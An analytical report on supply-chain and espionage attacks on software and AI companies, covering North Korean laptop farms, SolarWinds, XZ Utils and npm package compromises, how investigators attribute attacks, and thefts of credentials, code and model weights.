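Some North Koreans get inside companies by taking remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running in their own homes so that the workers appear to be in the country. Investigators call these homes laptop farms.

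*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an October 2026 indictment. Prosecutors allege that two Americans and ten people in China held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million, or roughly $43,000 per company. The defendants are a small part of the operation, so the $3 million is not an estimate of North Korea's total earnings from it.

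As employers have become more suspicious, the workers have adapted. The FBI says they now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them. Some workers hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do their work.

Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but they can also read their employer's code and may be able to change it. The advisory on WaterPlum mentions one worker who extorted a company over payment and published its source code. A worker with the right permissions could also put malicious code into a product without deceiving a maintainer, although neither Otto nor Greig reports such a case.

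The job schemes and the hacking also support each other. Greig reports that WaterPlum's hackers and the IT workers used the same internet addresses, and that North Koreans have applied for jobs with identity documents stolen from hacking victims. Identities stolen through fake job interviews can therefore be used to apply for real jobs.

### Are AI developers the goal or a route to cryptocurrency?

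So far, AI developers look more like a route to cryptocurrency than a target in themselves. Sapphire Sleet attacked a general web package in March, the AI framework Mastra in June and, if Wiz is right, Rust in August. Microsoft's list of what the Mastra malware collected includes wallets and browsing history but no AI models, training data or keys for AI services. Microsoft says the group looks for technology related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains.

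AI companies are also useful as a disguise. WaterPlum poses as an AI employer, presumably because many programmers want to work for one. At Binance, the hackers used an internal AI tool to get closer to the money. *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* (Kobie, 2026) says they exploited a flaw in the tool.

Some signs suggest a wider interest. The Hacker News reports that TraderTraitor has set up front companies to approach people who work in AI, cybersecurity, blockchain and recruitment. An AI engineer might own cryptocurrency or later join an exchange, so these approaches don't show what the group wants from people in AI. The malicious axios version ran inside OpenAI, but it also ran at organisations in many other industries, and the attackers couldn't choose which companies installed it.

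North Korea does steal technology. In 2024, the FBI, CISA and partners in South Korea and Britain warned of a spying campaign to advance the country's military and nuclear programmes. WaterISAC's *CISA Alert* (2024) attributes the campaign to the 3rd Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence service. The unit mainly targeted defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations for classified information and intellectual property. AI companies were not among the main targets, but the warning is more than two years old, and AI has become much more capable since.

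If Pyongyang wanted AI technology, its malware might search for model weights or training code before cryptocurrency wallets. A North Korean IT worker at an AI laboratory might copy research unrelated to their job. The 3rd Bureau might start attacking AI developers in place of groups that raise money. A search for keys to AI services would be weaker evidence of this motive, because thieves can resell the keys and North Korean groups already use AI to make deepfakes and disguise their faces in interviews.

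What the malware collects automatically can't rule out an interest in AI, because the backdoors in axios and Mastra let the attackers take anything else by hand. The most useful evidence would be a published record from an AI company breached this way, showing which files the attackers opened.

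## What do espionage services want from AI and software suppliers?

Espionage services want information, and they usually want to collect it for months or years without the victim noticing, because they lose the source if they are discovered. Thieves need access only until the money has moved, and the victim then finds out anyway.

Spies' main reasons to attack AI companies and other software suppliers are to steal research, get into the systems of the suppliers' customers, and prepare sabotage. There is good public evidence that spies have poisoned shared software to reach those customers. The best-documented effort to obtain AI research relied on direct break-ins instead.

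### When wide reach is a cost

A spy interested in only 12 organisations gains nothing by infecting 19,988 others, and is likely to be discovered much sooner. Suppose again that, in each environment running the malicious code, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that someone notices and reports it. With 20,000 environments, the first report comes after half an hour on average. With 12, it takes about 833 hours, or five weeks. If the spy also makes the malware ten times harder to notice, the average wait is nearly a year.

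This may be why spies use public registries less than criminals do. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) compares two kinds of supply-chain attack that Google tracked in 2025 and early 2026. Poisoning open-source packages takes much less planning and money than tampering with a vendor's own product or its updates, but people usually discover it quickly. Vendor tampering is still rare, and most known cases were espionage with deliberately limited targets.

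An espionage service can send the malicious version of the software only to chosen victims, or send it to everyone and exploit it further on only a few machines.

### Getting into a supplier's customers

#### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks and that often has access to much of the network it monitors. From March 2020, the company unknowingly distributed Orion updates that installed the attackers' backdoor on the systems of every customer that installed them. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the attackers information identifying the organisation. They could then either go further or switch the backdoor off permanently.

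In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House's response, said that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious SolarWinds update. She said the intruders had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, a total equal to roughly 0.6% of the 18,000. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked through the update. The two counts differ partly because the intruders also broke into some organisations by other routes.

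The backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network, which it had noticed after someone registered a new device to an employee's account. One of the few exploited victims therefore exposed the operation, rather than one of the thousands where the backdoor had done almost nothing. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, which denied involvement.

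#### Notepad++ and DAEMON Tools

Notepad++ is a free text editor that many developers use. In 2025, hackers broke into the company that hosted its update system. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government, reports that the hackers diverted selected users to servers that supplied malicious updates, while everyone else continued to receive the real ones.

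Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) found attacks on only about a dozen machines between July and October. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT service provider in Vietnam, and individuals in three countries. Kaspersky sees only its own customers, and Vanderlee and Carrera mention victims in South Korea and France, so the true total is higher. Kaspersky does not describe any of the three organisations as an AI developer. The attackers seem to have used a developer's tool to reach ordinary espionage targets.

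The Notepad++ attackers changed their malware and servers about once a month, and kept some access to the hosting company's systems until December. Notepad++'s developers announced the compromise in February 2026, more than six months after the first malicious update. The security company Rapid7 attributes the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese group.

The attackers behind the DAEMON Tools compromise used the SolarWinds approach. DAEMON Tools is a program for opening disk images. From 8 April 2026, its official website offered installers that contained a backdoor and carried the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky (2026) saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries. On most of these machines, the attackers tried only to collect a description of the computer and its software. They installed a second backdoor on about a dozen, which belonged to government, scientific,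 manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand. Kaspersky found their most advanced malware at only one organisation, an educational institution in Russia.

Some of the attackers' commands failed because they were misspelled, so a person was probably typing them. Manual work is another reason for spies to keep the number of victims small.

Kaspersky discovered the DAEMON Tools attack after about a month. It found Chinese text in the malware but did not attribute the attack to any group, and said in May that the motive could be espionage or extortion. In July, Google's researchers listed it among likely espionage cases.

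#### Careful targeting is not proof of espionage

Thieves can be as selective as espionage services. Vanderlee and Carrera consider North Korea's 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit the most significant recent case of tampering with a vendor's software. The hackers took over a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then changed the software to alter Bybit's transactions. They had a single target and needed to stay hidden only until the payment went through.

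It can also be unclear whether intruders were targeting a supplier's customers or the supplier itself. The Record's *Researchers report rare intrusion by suspected Chinese hackers into Russian tech firm* describes a group called Jewelbug, which had access to a Russian IT provider's build and code systems between January and May 2025. The case is unusual because China and Russia are supposed to be partners. The security company Symantec thinks Jewelbug may have been trying to attack the provider's customers. The group could have used its access to add malicious code to the provider's software, but it could also have simply copied the provider's own code.

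### The XZ Utils backdoor

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, took more than two years to prepare. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the tired maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one that contained a backdoor.

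The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service. It required a particular secret key, so other hackers could not have used it, and ordinary security scans of a server would not have revealed it. This suits a spy who wants lasting, exclusive access.

The XZ Utils backdoor was exposed after about five weeks, although the attacker had spent years working on this very widely used component. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the malicious versions had mainly reached test releases of Linux.

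The author of the backdoor is unknown. Many researchers suspect a state because the operation was patient and skilful, and made no money while it lasted. But no government has publicly named a culprit, and a private group could have hoped to sell the access for a very high price. The case therefore can't be counted as a known espionage operation, though it shows how long an attacker may be willing to wait.

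### Stealing AI research

The clearest public account of spies looking for AI research concerns UNC6508, Google's name for a group it links to the Chinese state. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, describe its attacks on medical, academic and military research institutions in the United States and Canada. The earliest known break-in was at a medical research university in September 2023, and the hackers were still active there in November 2025.

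The hackers got in through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Google could not confirm exactly how, but saw the group looking for outdated copies that institutions had left running beside the current version. Three months after breaking into the university, the hackers installed malware that recorded the passwords of people logging in. Whenever the university upgraded REDCap, the malware added itself to the new version.

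The malicious code arrived as part of an upgrade, which makes this a little like a supply-chain attack. But the hackers altered the university's own copy of REDCap, not the version its makers distribute to everyone, so they had to break into each institution separately. Choosing a program that many of their targets used still saved them work, because they could reuse the same methods and malware.

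More than a year after the break-in, the group used stolen passwords to take over an administrator's account. It then created a rule in the university's email system that secretly forwarded any message containing certain words, addresses or phone numbers to a Gmail account. Administrators normally use such rules to enforce company policy, and Google had not previously seen Chinese hackers use them to steal data.

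#### What the keywords reveal

Researchers usually have to infer spies' aims from the kind of organisation they attack, but in this case they could read the hackers' search terms. The terms covered artificial intelligence, drones, offensive hacking programmes, US military operations in the Indo-Pacific and medical research. One was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. Several were misspelt, which suggests that a person maintained the list.

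AI was therefore one interest among several, and Whitsell and colleagues say most of the terms concerned defence and technology. Google's September 2026 report puts more emphasis on AI and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, describes the group as specifically targeting proprietary AI research. Google may have found new evidence since June, or it may have stressed AI because that is the later report's subject.

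Neither account shows how much AI research the group obtained. Forwarded emails could contain unpublished results, plans and the names of people to target next. Email forwarding would be a poor way to steal a large model, because the weights are far too big to attach to a message.

Google has high confidence that UNC6508 was responsible and considers its aims consistent with the Chinese state's interests. Whitsell told CyberScoop (*Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*) that the known victims are likely "only a fraction" of the total and that the group remains active.

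*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of running AI models in its victims' cloud systems. This would give the hackers free computing power and make their activity harder for outsiders to monitor. A commercial AI provider, for example, might notice suspicious requests and close their account.

Google also reported that extortion gangs stole models, prompts and source code from companies in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. Extortionists have to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, so these cases are more likely to become public than thefts by spies. The known cases may therefore understate spies' share of AI theft.

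### How much of the hacking is espionage?

CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* covers the whole technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company, defines the sector as hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting. The company attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector to groups linked to China.

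That percentage leaves out criminals, who were responsible for 65% of all interactive intrusions, in which a person operates inside the victim's network. It also leaves out the North Korean remote workers whom CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima, who accounted for 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike excluded them because the large number of cases would have distorted the comparison.

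| Group | Share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 65% | All interactive intrusions |
| North Korean remote workers | 47% | State-sponsored interactive intrusions |
| China-linked groups | 58.5% | State-sponsored targeted intrusions, without the remote workers |
| Other North Korean groups | 22% | The same |
| Iran-linked groups | 14.6% | The same |
| Russia-linked groups | 4.9% | The same |

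The Chinese share of all interactive intrusions is about 11%, by a rough calculation. If criminals carried out 65%, states carried out at most 35%. Removing the 47% of state intrusions by remote workers leaves 18.6% of the total, and China's 58.5% of that remainder comes to 10.9%. This assumes that CrowdStrike counted "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions in the same way, which it may not have.

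The percentages could be based on a small number of cases. A total of 41 intrusions, with 24 linked to China, nine to North Korea, six to Iran and two to Russia, would produce exactly these four shares, though larger totals would also fit. If there were only 41, one more Russian case would have raised Russia's share from 4.9% to 7.1%.

#### Were the Chinese groups after AI?

CrowdStrike makes this claim more confidently in its press release than in its summary of the report. The summary says that AI is "likely a high-value target", citing China's goal of becoming technologically self-sufficient. The press release's headline says that China steals AI capabilities it can't build.

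The summary's examples support the more cautious version. One group went after email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Another tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations, most of them American, and a third used software flaws to keep long-term access to North American technology companies. These are direct intrusions, and none of the examples includes a stolen AI model. CrowdStrike also says that Chinese groups want access to technology companies' customers, so a break-in at a software company doesn't show that the hackers wanted its research.

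China denies the accusations. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and objected to "vilification and smears". eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) notes that China also rejected the White House's April accusation that organisations based mainly in China were copying American AI models on an industrial scale. The accusation concerned distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

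#### Russia's other methods

*Russian bears in cyberspace*, an overview by Estonia's cybersecurity authority (RIA), includes technology and cloud companies among the targets of Russian state hackers, so Russia's small share doesn't mean that its services have lost interest in technology suppliers. Governments and armed forces appear on the list more often, and CrowdStrike's figures for the technology sector would not include attacks on them.

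Recent Russian cases have also mostly involved direct intrusion. RFE/RL cites Microsoft's finding that hackers linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had broken into 5,000 consumer devices at 200 organisations since August 2025. Changing the settings of internet routers let them monitor the traffic passing through. The same group began 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office, according to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026*, but it had not planted the flaw.

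### Preparing sabotage

A state may break into a network to be able to damage it later, perhaps during a war. In February 2024, CISA and its partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, was doing this in American communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies suspected the group was preparing for sabotage partly because the networks held little information that would interest a spy. The group usually got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment, so this too was direct intrusion.

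The best-known sabotage through a poisoned component is NotPetya. In June 2017, GRU hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to distribute malware that destroyed data. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Almost any company that did business in Ukraine might have used M.E.Doc, so it suited attackers who wanted to disrupt the whole economy.

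Wide reach is much less of a problem for a saboteur than for a spy, because a saboteur needs to stay hidden only until the damage begins. A popular package could therefore be more useful for sabotage than for espionage, although an attacker who planted malicious code years in advance would face the same risk of discovery as whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor.

There is no comparable public case of a state poisoning an AI tool to prepare sabotage. CrowdStrike says Iranian groups moved from collecting intelligence to causing disruption as the conflict with the United States intensified, which suggests a state's aims can change quickly. A backdoor that lets a spy read files often lets the spy delete them too. The SolarWinds intruders could probably have damaged some of the networks they entered, but they are known only to have spied on them.

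## How do investigators decide who was behind an attack, and how much does it matter?

Investigators usually attribute an attack by comparing its traces with those of earlier attacks. If the same servers, code and habits appear in two attacks, the same people may have carried out both, but this doesn't reveal who they are. To name a person or a government, investigators usually need evidence from an informant, an intercepted message or a seized computer, and security companies rarely have it.

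*Six signals for threat attribution* describes three levels of attribution, following the scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan. The tactical level covers the technical details of an incident, the operational level identifies the campaign and the group running it, and the strategic level establishes who is responsible and why it matters politically.

### What attackers leave behind

Most malware contacts a server to get instructions or deliver stolen data. Investigators can look up who hosts the server, which domains have pointed to it, and whether other servers have the same unusual set-up. This evidence becomes less reliable over time, because attackers rent servers and a hosting company may later rent the same address to somebody else.

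Reused code is often stronger evidence, since programmers tend to keep their old function names and message formats, but it is much weaker evidence if the code is public or for sale. Working habits are also easy to copy. The attackers of axios and Mastra both published a harmless version of their extra dependency the day before the attack, but anyone could have learned to do this from the incident reports on axios.

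Tracing stolen cryptocurrency can also help identify the attacker. Most transfers are public, so investigators can follow the coins to addresses that a group has used before.

Attackers know about these methods, and some plant false clues. TrendAI's *Threat attribution framework* therefore recommends giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake or replace, and scoring it so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one analyst's opinion. TrendAI gives a set of related attacks a temporary name until it has enough evidence to name a group.

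### Low, medium and high confidence

Sophos, a security company, uses "high confidence" for judgements based on good, consistent evidence from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little sign of deception. It warns that such judgements can still be wrong. Moderate (or medium) confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence usually means the evidence is fragmentary or its source is doubtful.

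These levels describe the quality of the evidence, so medium confidence doesn't mean a 50% chance. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. According to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, the US intelligence standard has separate scales for confidence and probability, and analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. The article adds that intelligence assessments don't have to meet a court's standard of proof. Prosecutors in the TeamPCP case, by contrast, have to prove what two particular men did, which is much harder than showing that one group was behind several attacks.

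### Four names for one group

Several companies investigated the axios compromise separately, which makes it a good example of how attribution works. CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA likely compromises Axios npm package* (2026) gives the clearest reasons for its level of confidence. CrowdStrike recognised the malware as a new version of a program it had seen only from Stardust Chollima, its name for Sapphire Sleet. The attackers' server also had the same technical fingerprint as two others. Stardust Chollima had used one in December 2025, but Famous Chollima, another North Korean group, had used the other in May 2025.

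CrowdStrike attributed the attack to Stardust Chollima, a North Korean group, with moderate confidence. It could not rule out Famous Chollima, another North Korean group, because North Korean groups often share servers, but it thought Stardust Chollima more likely because the malware was more advanced than Famous Chollima's usual tools. It did not suggest a culprit from another country.

Larsen and colleagues list the server from May 2025 as suspected infrastructure of UNC1069, Google's name for the group behind the axios attack. Google and CrowdStrike therefore link the same server to groups they consider distinct. Both may be right if the groups shared it or used it at different times.

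Microsoft (2026) and Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* (2026) reached much the same conclusion under two more names.

| Investigator | Name for the group | Stated certainty | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | UNC1069 | None given | Improved version of the group's backdoor; connection through a VPN server it had used before |
| Microsoft | Sapphire Sleet | None given | Link between the group's servers and the account that created the malicious dependency |
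| CrowdStrike | Stardust Chollima | Moderate confidence | Malware seen only from this group; similar servers |
| Sophos | Nickel Gladstone | "Highly likely" | Identical file metadata; links to malware only this group uses |

The four companies examined the same malware and server, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked entirely separately. But each also compared the attack with its own records of earlier ones, and all four attributed it to a North Korean group that steals money.

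The names differ because each company defines its groups from the attacks it has seen. Two companies may define a group differently, which is why Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet "overlaps" with the groups other companies track. Microsoft dates the group's activity to at least March 2020, and Google dates it to at least 2018.

A company may also use its own name for a group that closely matches one another company has already named. Datadog Security Labs' *Stressed Pungsan* (2024) uses that name for the source of two malicious npm packages, although the attack closely resembled the work of a group Microsoft already called Moonstone Sleet. A separate name makes it easier to revise the attribution if later evidence shows that the groups are different. It also lets a company discuss an attack before it is ready to blame a country. According to CrowdStrike's *Naming Names*, the company's chief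 executive referred to "StellarParticle" rather than Russia when he testified to the US Senate about SolarWinds in February 2021.

Google had two naming systems, one from its Threat Analysis Group and one from the security company Mandiant. In July 2026, it began replacing them with a single system (*Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). Microsoft and CrowdStrike have compared their lists and, according to CrowdStrike, matched more than 80 groups. Microsoft calls the result a guide for translating between names and says there is no plan for a single standard.

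### Amazon's judgement on four compromises

On 29 July 2026, AWS attributed the compromises of typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios to Sapphire Sleet with medium confidence. Only the axios attack had already been publicly linked to the group. On the day of the debug and chalk attack, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that nobody had found a link to a particular group. Wiz's incident record *Qix npm package supply chain compromise* (2025), last edited three weeks later, names no culprit. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Links Debug and Chalk npm Hijack to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet* (2026), people regarded the attack as simple cryptocurrency theft for ten months.

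The link between axios and typo-crypto has the best published evidence. While studying the axios attackers, AWS found a connection to a domain registered in 2025, which led it to the malicious file in typo-crypto. AWS published the domain, the server's address and the file's digital fingerprint, so other investigators can check them.

Outsiders can check much less of the evidence for debug and chalk. AWS says it analysed the attackers' servers and that the campaigns shared code and techniques, including tampered npm packages and scripts that run during installation. It does not show which code the campaigns shared or which server connects debug and chalk to the other attacks. Most attacks on npm use tampered packages, so their use here is weak evidence of who was responsible.

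The installation scripts don't clearly fit all of the attacks. Axios certainly had one, but AWS itself describes the typo-crypto malware as waiting for a particular input. Wiz says the debug and chalk malware ran in visitors' browsers and had no way to report back or stay on a machine. AWS may have unpublished evidence, or it may have meant that each technique appeared in only some of the attacks.

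AWS does not explain why its confidence is only medium, but the uneven evidence would be a good reason. A claim that one group carried out several attacks is also less likely to be true than a claim that it carried out any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that Sapphire Sleet attacked axios, a 90% chance that it also compromised typo-crypto if it attacked axios, and a 70% chance that it was behind debug and chalk if it did both. The chance that it carried out all of them is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60%.

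#### Could somebody else have attacked debug and chalk?

The main alternative is that an ordinary criminal attacked debug and chalk. The attacker deceived the maintainer with a fake npm email, which takes far less preparation than the fake company and video call in the axios case. CrowdStrike describes a very similar attack two months earlier, in July 2025. An "unknown adversary" stole a maintainer's password with an imitation of npm's website, then published malicious versions of five packages, one with over 30 million weekly downloads. The same person could have carried out both attacks, or two attackers could have had the same simple idea.

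This explanation would need to account for the code and server evidence that AWS says it has. A criminal might have bought code from a supplier who also served the North Korean group, or rented a server the group had used. Copying could explain any similarity between the code used in the axios attack and the code used in the debug and chalk attack, because security companies had published parts of the latter six months before the axios attack. But copying does not easily explain code shared with typo-crypto. AWS found that malware only in 2026, so a stranger could hardly have copied it from a public report in September 2025.

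The stolen money is unlikely to settle the question, because the attacker stole almost nothing.

Other investigators agree with AWS about axios, but none seems to have publicly confirmed its judgement on debug and chalk. News reports don't add independent support, and some make the claim sound more certain than it is. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* (2026) doesn't mention that AWS has only medium confidence in it. The Stack's *Amazon blames North Korean group for npm package attacks* (2026) suggests that state backing may explain the attacks' sophistication, but the attacks spread widely mostly because the packages were popular.

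### When states and criminals look alike

Theft used to be a fairly good sign that an attacker was a criminal rather than a state. But North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to The Record, so a cryptocurrency theft could now be the work of either.

Investigators can identify who stole access to a system without learning who used it, because some criminals sell the access they steal. If TeamPCP stole a company's cloud key and sold it to an espionage service, investigators could correctly identify TeamPCP's malware and still not know who had read the company's files. Larsen and colleagues warned in March 2026 that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after the recent attacks, and that others might use them for anything from ransomware to further supply-chain attacks.

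Code is also weaker evidence once malware is public, as Shai-Hulud has been since May. In a case involving four npm packages with misspelled names, Tech Jacks Solutions attributes the original worm to TeamPCP and distinguishes that group from an unknown second attacker. It has only medium confidence in each judgement.

AI may weaken this kind of evidence further. AWS says that malicious packages could once be recognized by broken language, copied text or a function that appeared in several samples, and that generative AI removes many of these signs. AWS was writing about detection, but investigators use the same signs to connect attacks.

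A political victim doesn't prove a political motive. TeamPCP's attack on the Trivy scanner hit the European Commission, but it also hit the owners of thousands of other build pipelines that installed the scanner. Malware that acted only in one country or searched for government documents would be better evidence of a political motive.

### Do defenders need to know who did it?

Cris Thomas, a security advocate at Semgrep, thinks most defenders don't need to know who was behind an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios* reports that he wants governments and police to handle attribution while defenders concentrate on attackers' techniques. He accepts that telling one group from another can help, but he told SC Media that "whether it is North Korea or Canada is less relevant" (*Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet*, 2026).

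He is right about the first hours after an attack. A company that installed the malicious axios version had to isolate the machine and replace its credentials, whoever had sent the malware. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* also expresses doubt that dramatic names for hacking groups help network defenders much.

Connecting attacks to one another is more useful than knowing the attackers' nationality. AWS found the typo-crypto malware this way, then added it to a public database where other companies could find it. AWS needed to know that the same people were involved, but not which country they came from.

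The group's identity also helps a victim guess what will happen next. Someone who loses credentials to TeamPCP should expect other criminals to buy them. A victim of Sapphire Sleet has more reason to worry about cryptocurrency wallets, and about the attackers returning to a valuable machine. After the axios attack, CrowdStrike predicted that the group would expand its operations, and the Mastra attack, which Microsoft attributes to the group, followed less than three months later.

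Some decisions depend heavily on which country or individuals were responsible. A company that pays a ransom to a sanctioned group can face penalties in the United States even if it didn't know who it was paying. Kuehn (2023) argues that states need high-confidence attribution before they can hold attackers accountable through criminal charges or sanctions. By that standard, Amazon's judgement on debug and chalk would not be enough on its own. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds that attackers can't be sure of staying anonymous, and that this risk makes deterrence possible.

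Thomas and his critics may therefore disagree less than they seem to. As Lin argues, the kind of attribution that matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network administrator can use even a low-confidence link between two attacks, because searching for a few extra files takes little effort. A government that wrongly accuses another country faces much more serious consequences.

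### What security companies can't see

Most figures about these attacks come from security companies, which mainly see attacks on their own customers, and those customers may not be typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack hits 5% of large companies and 1% of small ones. If 90% of a security company's customers are large, it would find that the attack hit 4.6% of its customers. If only 10% of all companies are large, the rate across all companies is 1.4%.

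Wiz's finding that the debug and chalk code reached 10% of cloud environments is based on its own data. AWS repeats the figure as "roughly 1 in 10 cloud environments" without mentioning this. The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's figures on who attacks technology companies.

A security company can also miss what happens outside its customers' networks. Sophos detected the axios malware among its customers at about 00:45 UTC, 24 minutes after the attackers published it, and initially found no evidence that they had done anything further on the infected machines. They could still have done more at companies that don't use Sophos.

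Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* cites StepSecurity's finding that the axios malware tried to contact its server from more than 12,000 projects. This is better evidence of reach than a download count, because the malware had to run before it could make contact. But StepSecurity counted only projects its own tool monitored, so the true total was probably higher. Without knowing how many projects the tool monitored, nobody can calculate an infection rate from this figure.

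Security companies also have a reason to publish alarming numbers, because they sell protection. Some errors are probably just careless. CrowdStrike says developers download axios more than 100,000 times a week, while Microsoft says over 70 million and Google says over 100 million.

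## Can a supply-chain attack steal or alter an AI model?

Supply-chain attacks have stolen credentials and source code from AI companies. No company hit in 2026 has reported that attackers stole a leading model's weights this way or secretly changed its model. Researchers have shown that secret changes are possible, though mostly in small models.

A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it can't take back stolen code, data or weights. A secretly changed model could be worse than any theft, because the company would keep supplying it to customers.

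### Stolen credentials

Two supply-chain attacks reached OpenAI in 2026. In March, the malicious version of axios ran in the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, although the signing certificate probably did not leak. In May, TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud worm infected two employees' devices through the TanStack packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware got into some of the internal code repositories these employees could access and stole a limited amount of credential material. According to the company, the attack affected no other information or code. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials.

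The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, including the Mac and Windows versions. A fake ChatGPT app signed with one of them could record everything its users typed, even if the attacker had no access to the model. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates, but it replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps, for the second time in five weeks. After the March attack, it had begun setting up its computers to reject very new packages, but the two infected devices did not have the new settings yet.

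Other stolen keys let a thief use a model without having a copy of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) says this has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. The thief loses access when the owner revokes the key, and until then the provider can see every request.

### Stolen data and code

The same worm hit the French AI company Mistral. It infected a developer's device and published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the malicious versions stayed up for about three hours. The npm versions could not run because they relied on a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the Python version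 also carried a destructive component aimed at systems in Israel and Iran.

TeamPCP then offered Mistral's internal code for sale. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports an asking price of $25,000 for five gigabytes. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* says the group claimed to have about 450 repositories, covering training, fine-tuning and the systems that run the models. Nobody has independently verified the claim. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories, its research environments or its users' data.

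Five gigabytes divided among 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each, which is plausible for code but far too little for the weights of a large model. Training code can still be valuable to a competitor because it may show which methods a company uses and which it has abandoned.

The campaign also reached Mercor, a supplier of training data that recruits specialists to help AI companies train their models. Cluley (2026), in *Shai-Hulud hackers*, traces the breach to the compromise of the Trivy scanner, which also led to the LiteLLM attack. A supplier like Mercor may know what its customers want their next models to learn, so a thief could gain some insight into several laboratories by breaking into one company.

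Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the victims, who have an interest in reassuring customers. A victim may also find "no evidence" of a theft because its logs were incomplete. OpenAI did hire an outside forensics firm for both of its investigations, and Mistral later admitted more than it had in its advisory, which reported no impact on its global infrastructure.

### Stolen weights

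Criminals have stolen proprietary models, but not necessarily through poisoned packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the extortion gangs in Google's September 2026 report took models and other AI data from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical, and media and entertainment organisations in North America and Europe.

SecurityBrief US describes two of the cases. In one, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then demanded a ransom. In the other, attackers took source code, prompts, skills, secrets and "model scripts" from a company that generates media with AI. The scripts are probably programs for running or training a model rather than its weights. SecurityBrief US treats these thefts separately from supply-chain attacks. The thefts show that criminals can steal a company's model and see a use for it, but the healthcare model may have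 been much smaller than a leading commercial one.

#### Why weights are harder to remove than keys

A large model's weights can fill terabytes, far more than a credential, which is a short piece of text. The table's figures are based on two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and a thief's upload speed of 100 megabits per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | Upload time |
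|---|---|---|
| An access key | About 100 bytes | Far less than a second |
| The files TeamPCP offered for sale | 5 gigabytes | 7 minutes |
| A model with 7 billion parameters | 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |

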